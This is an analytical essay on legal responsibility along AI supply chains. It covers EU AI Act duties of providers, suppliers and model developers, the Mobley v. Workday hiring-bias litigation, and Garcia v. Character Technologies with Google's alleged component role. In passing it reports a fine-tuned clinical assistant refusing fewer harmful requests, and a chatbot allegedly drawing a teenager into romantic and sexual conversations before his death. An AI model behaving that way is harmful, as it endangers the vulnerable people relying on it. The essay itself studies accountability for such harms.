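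The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exclusion protects a small firm that never meant its calendar software for medical use, and it warns customers. But a vendor could put the exclusion into every contract, even if it suspects that some customers will ignore it. A customer that ignores it takes on all the provider's obligations without any right to the vendor's help. The exclusion appears to cover only a change of purpose, because a system that is already high-risk cannot be changed into one. The vendor of a high-risk recruitment system therefore could not use it to avoid helping a company that rebrands or modifies that system.

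### What suppliers must agree to

Article 25 also covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system but have not been its provider. The provider must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

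The article does not specify this information beyond referring to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) therefore goes through the provider's duties and proposes what suppliers might share for each. For risk management, a supplier could state which risks it has identified, what it has done about them and how far it has tested its product. For accuracy, it could explain how performance varies between uses and what might reduce it. It could also send warnings and updates after the sale.

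Records of what the system did are harder to obtain. A provider must keep automatically generated logs only if it controls them, and when a model runs on a cloud platform, some of the logs belong to the platform. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a 2026 article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, points out that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt or the retrieved documents. Without those details, the company that must explain a decision may be unable to reconstruct it. The Act also requires providers to investigate serious incidents but, as Schnurr notes, does not separately require suppliers to help. An integrator that wants help after an accident would have to secure it beforehand in the written agreement.

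Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source license do not need a written agreement with the companies that use them in high-risk systems. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so, taken literally, the rule requires the developer of a freely downloadable model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it. Article 25 does not explain how the developer could do this when companies have downloaded the model without contacting it.

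### What model developers owe to those who build on their models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties of their own since August 2025, and these apply even if nobody uses the model in a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must write documentation specifically for companies that integrate its model and give it to them without waiting for a request. The documentation covers:

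- the tasks the model is intended for and the uses its developer permits,
- its architecture, size, and the formats of its inputs and outputs,
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it,
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it, and how the developer selected that data.

Developers must give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations, but the Act's list of what it must contain does not mention the results of safety tests. An integrator could learn what kind of data the developer tested the model on without learning how often the model gave dangerous answers. The integrator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without those results, though a developer may read its duty more narrowly. The developer must also keep more detailed technical documentation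 for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but integrators have no general right to see it.

Some open-source developers are exempt from both kinds of documentation. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model for free, and must publish its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act does not require them to send those reports to the integrators whose products use the model.

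A developer outside the EU can also avoid a model provider's duties by excluding use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product sold there, that company counts as the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model might seem to have created a new one. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission set a test for deciding when it takes on a model provider's duties:

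C₂ > C₁ / 3

Here C₁ is the number of computing operations used to train the original model, and C₂ is the number used to modify it. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The threshold for modifiers would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations for a model trained with 10²³, and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one at the systemic-risk threshold.

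Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these figures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A medical software firm then fine-tunes it once on 8,000 consultations of about 1,000 tokens each:

C₁ = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

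C₂ = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁷

The firm would need more than 600,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. Yet when Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical assistant on the same number of consultations, it refused far fewer harmful requests afterwards. The Commission's test measures only the computing used for a modification, so it misses such changes.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. There is a good case for this, since a medical firm that adapts a model cannot document training it did not carry out. Even above the threshold, a company that modifies a model only has to document its own changes and the new data. But the guidelines offer no intermediate step, such as requiring the company to repeat the main safety tests and publish the results.

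Even below the threshold, the firm must follow the separate rules for AI systems. If its medical product is high-risk, the firm must test the finished product, however little computing it used. Otherwise, the Act does not require anyone to repeat the safety tests. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Applying the rules to the clinic

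The clinic's booking assistant is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses, none of which resembles moving appointments. The assistant is not a safety component either. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, automation or efficient service do not qualify.

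The patient's injury does not change this classification, which depends on what the provider intends the system to do. But the software firm cannot settle the classification just by calling its product a calendar tool. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, providers should document both intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, according to *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Patients will predictably ask a clinic's website about medicines, and the firm told the assistant to answer other questions, so a regulator could argue that the product's purpose was wider than booking. The firm could strengthen its position by blocking medical questions, which would also protect patients. It might instead just add "not for medical advice" to its documentation, which would protect them much less.

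If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act gives the patient little protection. The firm must ensure that patients know they are dealing with an AI system, and the model developer must give integrators its general documentation unless the open-source exemption applies. But Article 25 gives the firm no right to obtain test results or technical access, and the Act does not require the clinic to have anyone read the conversations. Schnurr explains that EU market surveillance law covers AI systems at every level of risk. That law requires a provider to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system endangers health, so the firm may have a duty to alert them. It can do so only if it hears about the injury, and the Act does not require the clinic to report the injury when the system is not high-risk. EU product liability law and national law determine whether the patient can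 claim compensation.

Small changes to the example would make the system high-risk. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. Software that advises individual patients on doses would normally count as a medical device, and it would be high-risk if EU law required an outside body to assess it. The table assumes that the law requires this assessment.

| Change | Who is the provider | Who must help the provider |
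|---|---|---|
| The software firm sells a version that advises patients on doses | Software firm | Its suppliers, under written agreements |
| The clinic has the booking assistant decide which patients need emergency care | Clinic | The software firm, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| A hospital group puts its own name on the dosage version | Hospital group, subject to its contract with the firm | The software firm |
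| The clinic connects the dosage version to patient records, which affects its compliance and which the original assessment did not foresee | Clinic | The software firm |

The dosage version comes closest to what Article 25 seems designed for. The software firm chose the purpose, can change the product and can refuse to launch it if its suppliers won't provide enough information. The clinic that starts using the assistant to sort emergency patients is in a much worse position, because it would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not write, and it may employ no engineers. These duties should deter any clinic that knows the rule. But if the assistant's instructions are easy to edit, an employee could change its purpose with one sentence without realizing that the clinic had become a provider. If the firm's terms of use ruled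 out high-risk uses, the firm would not have to explain how the assistant works.

### Platforms, several models and unaware web services

Even the software firm may struggle to get the help it is entitled to, because Article 25 relies on the provider being able to identify its suppliers and reach an agreement with them. Schnurr describes several common arrangements in which the provider cannot do so.

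One problem is that an integrator that gets a model through a cloud platform has a contract with the platform but may have none with the model's developer. The same can happen with intermediate products. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models, so an integrator that builds on Copilot deals with Microsoft, which may not have full information about the model. Fine-tuning can add a company that supplies data, and a product that searches documents may depend on a collection that changes constantly.

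A system with several models involves more of these relationships. Schnurr gives the example of a financial adviser made up of separate AI agents that analyze data, analyze trades, carry out trades and evaluate risk. Each agent may run on a different model, so the integrator would need information about all of the models, and someone would also have to test them together. The company that assembled the product may see no reason to run those tests if it sells the product for general use, because the need arises only when a customer puts it to a high-risk use.

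Linked systems can also go wrong after each has passed its own assessment. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its score helps set the dose of anesthetic and the threshold for alarms on the ward. The alarm system informs decisions about beds and discharge. The first vendor then updates its system to improve its accuracy for elderly patients, as its conformity assessment allowed. The scores now have a slightly different meaning, so the ward alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. No system has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear which company should have checked the effect on the others.

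According to Pinsent Masons, the draft classification guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system when determining whether it is high-risk. This would stop a company from avoiding the high-risk classification by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. It does not settle who is the provider of the whole system when, as in the hospital, the customer has linked products from four vendors.

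An AI agent may consult a search engine or another online service during a task, and the result can affect what the agent does next. The connection exists only during the task, so the service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and a written agreement is hardly practical. The open-source exemption usually does not apply, because free online services are rarely available under an open-source license.

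The rule on changing a system's purpose also works badly for AI agents. Suppose a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant and connects it to its internal systems. The assistant might compare job candidates while carrying out a broader request, even though nobody chose to use it for recruitment. Schnurr argues that the rule is a poor fit when a purpose emerges from the system's behavior rather than a company's decision. Classifying every such company as a provider would impose heavy duties on ordinary users of office software, but exempting them all would leave some high-risk uses without a provider.

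Schnurr proposes passing information through long supply chains by following the existing contracts. The integrator would ask the cloud platform for what it needs, and the platform would ask the model developer. This is more practical than requiring the integrator to find and contact every company upstream, and it still works when suppliers change. However, the wording of Article 25 suggests a direct approach, since it mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and each supplier.

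Schnurr would also limit the duty under this part of Article 25 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Under the two proposals together, a developer whose model reaches the integrator through a cloud platform would have to help only as far as its contract with the platform required. Schnurr leaves how much of the duty should pass upstream to future guidance. A small integrator would then depend on the platform to negotiate on its behalf, although it has little bargaining power over the platform. Requiring platforms to pass on specified information from developers would close much of this gap.

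CERRE's members have different interests. A website such as Booking.com would benefit from a rule that exempts services with no direct contract, but following the contracts would give a cloud platform such as Microsoft's more work.

### Trade secrets and cost

Suppliers have reasons to resist broad requests for information. Source code, internal documents and a model's parameters can be trade secrets, performance figures may be useful to competitors, and details of security weaknesses could help attackers. Article 25 preserves trade secret protection when a first provider hands over information to its successor. It does not extend this protection to the written agreements with suppliers, but a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction does.

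Cost is the other objection. A company with thousands of customers could receive a very large number of questions, some of them speculative, and Schnurr warns that legitimate requests could get stuck among the rest. Some suppliers might withdraw from high-risk markets, and hospitals, for example, would then lose access to useful tools. Schnurr does not estimate these costs or how many suppliers would leave. A supplier with many customers can also spread some of the cost by answering a common question once and publishing the answer.

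Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts about their products and share test procedures and performance data under confidentiality agreements. They would give highly sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party that could check it. The Act does not currently provide for a supplier to meet its duty by informing a regulator instead of its customer, so this option would need further guidance.

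Suppliers could also decline requests that are not necessary to meet a specific obligation under the Act. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more its supplier would have to share. For the dosage assistant, this standard would justify asking how often the model gives wrong doses and whether the next version does better. The answers would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A request for the training data would be harder to justify.

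Schnurr would also let suppliers issue a statement ruling out high-risk uses, as first providers already can. The statement would not protect a supplier that had marketed its product for high-risk use or knowingly accepted that use in an existing contract. The Act's text has no such exception for first providers, although they might be able to abuse the exclusion in the same way.

### What applies now

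The duties of general-purpose model developers already apply. The Commission has been able to fine developers that violate them since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's early enforcement has dealt with developers' own conduct. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how they have changed their security and risk assessment in response.

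The high-risk rules, including Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The emergency triage assistant would therefore have to comply in 2027, and the dosage assistant, as a medical device, in 2028. Legislators postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management.

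Guidance on the supply chain is also late. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, but they had not appeared by early December. The AI Office also appears not to have issued model contract terms for providers and suppliers. Under Article 25 it "may" do so, but there is no deadline and the terms would be voluntary. According to Schnurr, integrators are already asking their suppliers what help they will get with the high-risk rules. For now, each integrator has to negotiate that help itself.

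## Workday and hiring software: dividing responsibility between vendor and employer

American courts face a similar problem in dividing responsibility for hiring software under discrimination laws that predate it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the company that supplies the software rather than the employers that turned them down. Workday builds and runs a recruitment platform, and the employers, as deployers, post jobs on it and use it to sort applications. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do. The rulings so far concern whom the applicants can sue, who may join the suit and what evidence they can get.

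### The allegations and the 2024 rulings

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One job at Hewlett Packard closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant.

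Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. One problem was that the complaint left unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory" (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024).

In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the rewritten complaint to proceed. Federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's legal agent if the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as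 true, so the ruling means only that Mobley would have a valid claim if his account is right.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone. She let his claims of disparate impact proceed, which occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the motive. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers.

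Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents' actions but does not make the agents themselves liable. Judge Lin responded with a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

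The example is a good reason to let applicants sue vendors, but it fits the surviving claims less well. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its software does, so the employer could still be answerable even if Workday were not. The practical argument for suing the vendor is stronger for those claims. An applicant with 100 rejections would otherwise need 100 lawsuits, and no single employer's records would show a pattern across all the employers.

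### The spreadsheet and the screening tool

Judge Lin did not make every software company a legal agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the company whose email service carries the rejections has taken part in the decision. According to the complaint, Workday's software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommends some candidates and rejects others itself.

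The court's test is based on the function the employer has handed over, regardless of whether a person or a program performs it. Judge Lin drew on an older case in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits using tables that set lower payments for women. She wrote that, under Workday's reasoning, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculation.

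The facts may differ from the complaint. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a commentary by a law firm that advises employers, points out that a rejection within an hour may only mean that the applicant failed a simple minimum requirement the employer had set. The software would then have worked like the spreadsheet. A fast rejection is evidence that a computer applied a rule, but not of who set that rule.

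### The age collective

In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, a lawsuit that other affected people can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations". An applicant qualifies only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them with a result other than a recommendation, and then either sent that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

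Workday objected that nobody fits this description because it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants, and employers can turn its AI features off or ignore them. Judge Lin noted that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and that software can take part in a decision without making the final one. Workday also argued that the effect of its tools varies between employers. She replied that a single system could still have an overall effect that statistics could reveal.

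The certification is preliminary. For now, its only effect is that eligible people receive notice of the lawsuit, and Workday can later ask the court to break up the collective. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. The collective is smaller than this figure, which some accounts give as its size. Many people apply for dozens of jobs, and the figure includes applications from younger people and from those whom the AI never scored.

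### When the score depends on both companies

The 2025 order uses the spreadsheet distinction to define the collective. It excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer selected, even if the screening ran on Workday's platform. The distinction works well when one company clearly made the choice, but most scores have more than one source.

One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and an application. It then reports the match to the employer as, for example, strong, good, fair or low. The vendor's model determines what counts as a skill and how close the match is. The employer writes the posting, turns the feature on and decides which ratings are high enough.

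An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose the tool rates 40 percent of younger applicants strong and another 40 percent good. For older applicants, the figures are 30 and 40 percent. The ratio between the groups' chances is

R = share of older applicants who advance / share of younger applicants who advance

A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

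| Employer's setting | Younger applicants who advance | Older applicants who advance | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only "strong" matches | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| "Strong" and "good" matches | 80% | 70% | 0.88 |
| The same, plus the employer's own graduation-date rule, which removes nine in ten older applicants | 80% | 7% | 0.09 |

The vendor's model is identical in all three rows. In the first two, it produces the whole gap, but the employer's cut-off determines whether the gap looks serious. In the third, nearly all the damage comes from the graduation-date rule, a simple spreadsheet-style filter that runs on the vendor's computers. An older applicant in that row who also received a "low" rating could still belong to the collective, because the order does not depend on how much weight the employer gave the rating. Schnurr's retailer, which lowered its cut-off, raises the same difficulty under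 the EU AI Act.

Software that learns from the employer is even harder to classify. Mobley alleges that a second tool, Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. If so, the bias began with the employer, but the vendor built a system that copies it. Judge Lin left open until a later stage how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. Workday's lawyers said that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, though they offered no evidence at the time. If they are right, part of the responsibility may lie with companies that are not in the lawsuit.

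In principle, an expert could separate the vendor's contribution from the employer's by running the same applications through the tool under different settings. The expert would need the model, the applications and a record of each employer's settings, and no single company readily supplies all three.

In 2024, while the case was under way, Workday bought HiredScore, another maker of screening software. Judge Lin expanded the collective in July 2025 to cover two of HiredScore's AI features. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology. Lin postponed deciding whether HiredScore's scoring differs too much for a joint case.

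### Who has the evidence

To show disparate impact, the applicants must establish a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity. The first step requires data on applicants whom the software scored, including some indication of their age. Workday stores those records on its servers, but under its contracts the records belong to the employers and Workday's access to them is restricted.

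The contracts make an exception for court orders. In 2025, Judge Lin thought Workday could probably use this exception to identify people who should receive notice of the lawsuit. A year later, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the data as evidence. She found that the exception did not give Workday legal "control" of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

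The applicants then argued that Workday at least possesses the data. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court rejected this argument in July 2026 because the records are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. The accountability horizon here comes partly from contract terms, because Workday stores the information that would show how its tools treat people across thousands of employers but has agreed not to look at it freely.

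The applicants therefore have to get the data from employers, and some subpoenaed employers told them to ask Workday instead. The applicants' lawyers also lost time, having sent no subpoenas by mid-January although they had received a customer list in October 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticized them for this in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

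The applicants also cannot obtain Workday's tests for bias. Magistrate Judge Beeler ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the tests of Candidate Skills Match, including their data, code and results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted them to a regulator. The applicants argued that Workday advertises its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Judge Lin upheld this part of the decision in June.

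Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends such cases, warns that Workday could lose the privilege over its test results if it uses favorable ones to defend itself in court. It also recommends the arrangement as a model for other companies. That advice makes sense for a defendant, but it is bad for safety. Workday's claim rested partly on restricting access to people who needed the tests for legal advice, so a vendor that follows the advice has a reason to keep its results from the employers that rely on its software.

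The applicants did win their request for Workday's federal filings on the makeup of its workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. The filings may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they cover only one employer and cannot replace applicants' scores at other employers.

The applicants can still prove a disparity by collecting records from enough employers, using the graduation dates on many applications to estimate age. Proving that Workday's model caused the disparity will be harder, because they also need to know which features each employer used and how. An employer can document its own settings and calculate its own rejection rates by age, but it can't explain the model's ratings or count on the vendor's tests to defend it. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) therefore advises employers to negotiate rights to their scoring data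 and any bias test results before they sign, and to test for disparities themselves.

### The 2026 claims and the class hearing

While the parties fought over evidence, three more named plaintiffs joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed the California claims to proceed even for applicants living outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its California headquarters. Workday argued that its liability had to depend on that of its customers. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Lin disagreed because under California law a legal agent is liable for its own part in the discrimination. The applicants would therefore not have to win against an employer first.

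She also let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as patterns that suggest medical leave. Workday called the claims false in a statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). It said its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, and that it tests them rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The public can't check the claim about testing while the tests stay privileged.

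Workday also disputes whether the federal age law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have said it does not. Judge Lin has ruled that applicants can sue, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court eventually sides with Workday, the collective action over age bias could end without a decision on whether the software is biased.

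The applicants have asked to turn the case into a full class action, which Workday opposed in November. Judge Lin will hear the request on March 9, 2027.

### How much weight the software carries

The fullest academic treatment of the legal-agent theory, Chang's essay *Algorithm as Agent* in the *Stanford Law Review*, supports the theory and criticizes Workday's defense. Workday has argued that part of the age claim rests on the views of a federal agency, to which courts no longer defer since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. Others extend that argument to the whole legal-agent theory. Chang answers that the theory comes from the words "any agent" in the statutes and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", so it survives even though the federal agency has withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring.

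The ordinary meaning of "agent" is also hard to apply, because a legal agent normally works under the control of the company it represents, and employers can't inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch features off, override results or cancel the contract. But customers of almost any online service can do the same, so this kind of control does little to distinguish Workday from a company that makes spreadsheet software.

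Chang's second test, "decisional weight", distinguishes between vendors more clearly than the first. Under this test, a vendor is a legal agent if its output effectively decides who advances. HiredScore is harder to classify because recruiters review its recommendations. Chang would treat the vendor as a legal agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, but not if they use them as one input among several.

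Treating a vendor as an employer's legal agent when recruiters follow its software's recommendations is a sensible way to look past a recruiter who merely clicks "approve". But it makes the vendor's status depend on how its customers behave. A vendor could be a legal agent for a company whose recruiters follow every recommendation, but not for another company that uses the same software differently. To know its status, the vendor would need to know how often each customer overrides the recommendations, which the contracts that limit its access to applicant data may prevent. On this theory, the developer of an open-weight model that an employer downloads and runs itself would not be a legal agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. A defect in such a model could still affect applicants at many companies.

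Chang argues that liability would not cripple software companies, since staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades. Vendors and employers can also shift the cost between themselves with an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. An indemnity determines which company pays, but it does not give either company the information it would need to prevent the discrimination.

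### Colorado's statute and California's rules

Colorado tried to divide these duties in advance. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, including hiring. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Developers also had to give deployers documentation that included how they had evaluated the system for discrimination. If they discovered discrimination, they had to report it to the state's attorney general and to known deployers. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact, and offer people an explanation and an appeal after an adverse decision.

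The law would have given the Workday applicants and employers much of what they lack. The employer would have had a right to information about the vendor's testing and a duty to act on it. Applicants would have gained less, because only the attorney general could have enforced the law.

The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new version drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system, explain adverse decisions and offer human review.

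California has gone further toward the court's approach. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, even through an automated system. As Chang notes, the wording closely follows Judge Lin's reasoning. The definition makes it easier to sue vendors in California but does not itself require them to show customers any test results.

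## Character.AI and Google: the liability of a technology supplier

The Workday applicants sued the company that supplied the finished software. The plaintiff in a Florida lawsuit went one step further up the supply chain and sued Google, which had supplied technology and computing power to the chatbot maker Character.AI. The claim relied mainly on product liability law, under which manufacturers must pay for injuries that their defective products cause. It did not depend on treating a vendor as someone's legal agent.

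Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent about ten months using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI-generated characters. His parents had taken him to a therapist, who did not know he was using the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that he had become dependent on the app, that its characters had engaged him in romantic and sexual conversations, and that its design had led to his death.

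Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies had trained its own model and built the app around it, so it was both the model developer and the integrator. Google provided its cloud platform and, according to Garcia, had helped create the model.

### Two ways a component maker can be liable

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. As in the Workday case, she had to assume at this stage that the complaint's factual allegations were true. According to Edwards, Saxon and Harmon's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), she treated the app as a product only where the alleged defects lay in its design, such as missing age checks, and not in the ideas its characters expressed.

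Google had not sold the app, so Garcia argued that it had made a component. The maker of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The component's maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A brake maker that ships cracked discs could be liable under the first rule. It could be liable under the second if its engineers helped a carmaker fit sound discs to a vehicle too heavy for them.

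Judge Conway's reasoning mostly follows the second route, beginning with the technology. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to form their own company. Garcia alleged that Google had first built the model behind Character.AI and had contributed intellectual property to the app. Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if the founders had merely used technology similar to what it had made public. She cited a case in which brand-name drug companies had not supplied a component merely because a generic drug maker copied a brand-name label. But Garcia's allegation of a direct contribution was enough.

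Character Technologies and Google became partners in May 2023, and Google provided cloud access to the specialized processors that ran the model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. According to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product" without those processors. Conway thought this level of involvement supported the claim that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but its role did not amount to substantial participation.

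Garcia said the resulting defect was the humanlike manner of the characters, which led her son to read too much into what they wrote.

Google replied in court that the complaint did not identify any Google-owned part in the app or any substantial role for Google in integrating one. A spokesperson told Claims Journal (2025) that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed any component of the app. Being a separate company is not a defense on its own, because component makers are usually separate from the manufacturer. The claim that Google designed no component would, if true, have defeated much of the case, but a judge could not test it at this stage.

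The dates in the order also weaken Garcia's argument. When the cloud partnership began, the app had been public for months and Sewell had been using it for weeks. The partnership may have kept the app running for most of the time he used it, but it began too late to have shaped the original design. Google's $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology and rehire its founders came in August 2024, after his death. Renting out processors also differs from deciding how a chatbot talks to teenagers, and Conway did not explain how renting them out showed that Google took part in those decisions.

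Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The claim required that Google knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial assistance. Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, so Conway found it plausible that the company knew the app was defective. Routine business services do not count as substantial assistance, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer.

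Law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that Google or the startup might have addressed those early concerns after 2021. Evidence that either had done so could have undone the finding on knowledge later in the case.

### Would an ordinary supplier be liable?

In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, warned that cloud, hardware and model suppliers could face similar claims. Goldman asked whether any developer that lets others build on its model might now be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it was not careless. He feared developers would respond by offering only their own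 products. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, reads the ruling more narrowly, as a warning to suppliers that help customize and integrate their components.

The narrower reading fits the order better. The cloud platform in the clinic's supply chain has no part in designing the booking assistant, and its standard service is too routine to count as aiding and abetting. The model's developer is more exposed, because the first route requires no close relationship. If the model readily gave dangerous advice on medicines in ordinary use, the patient could argue that it was defective. But if the model declined such questions until the software firm told it to be friendly, neither route would fit well, because the model would be sound by itself and the developer would have had no part in the integration. The software firm would probably bear the loss. That is reasonable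 if the firm could have tested the combination, but a small firm may be unable to pay.

Conway's point about public technology is harder to apply to open-weight models. It concerned a company that builds something similar to a published design, whereas a firm that downloads a model puts the developer's actual work into its product.

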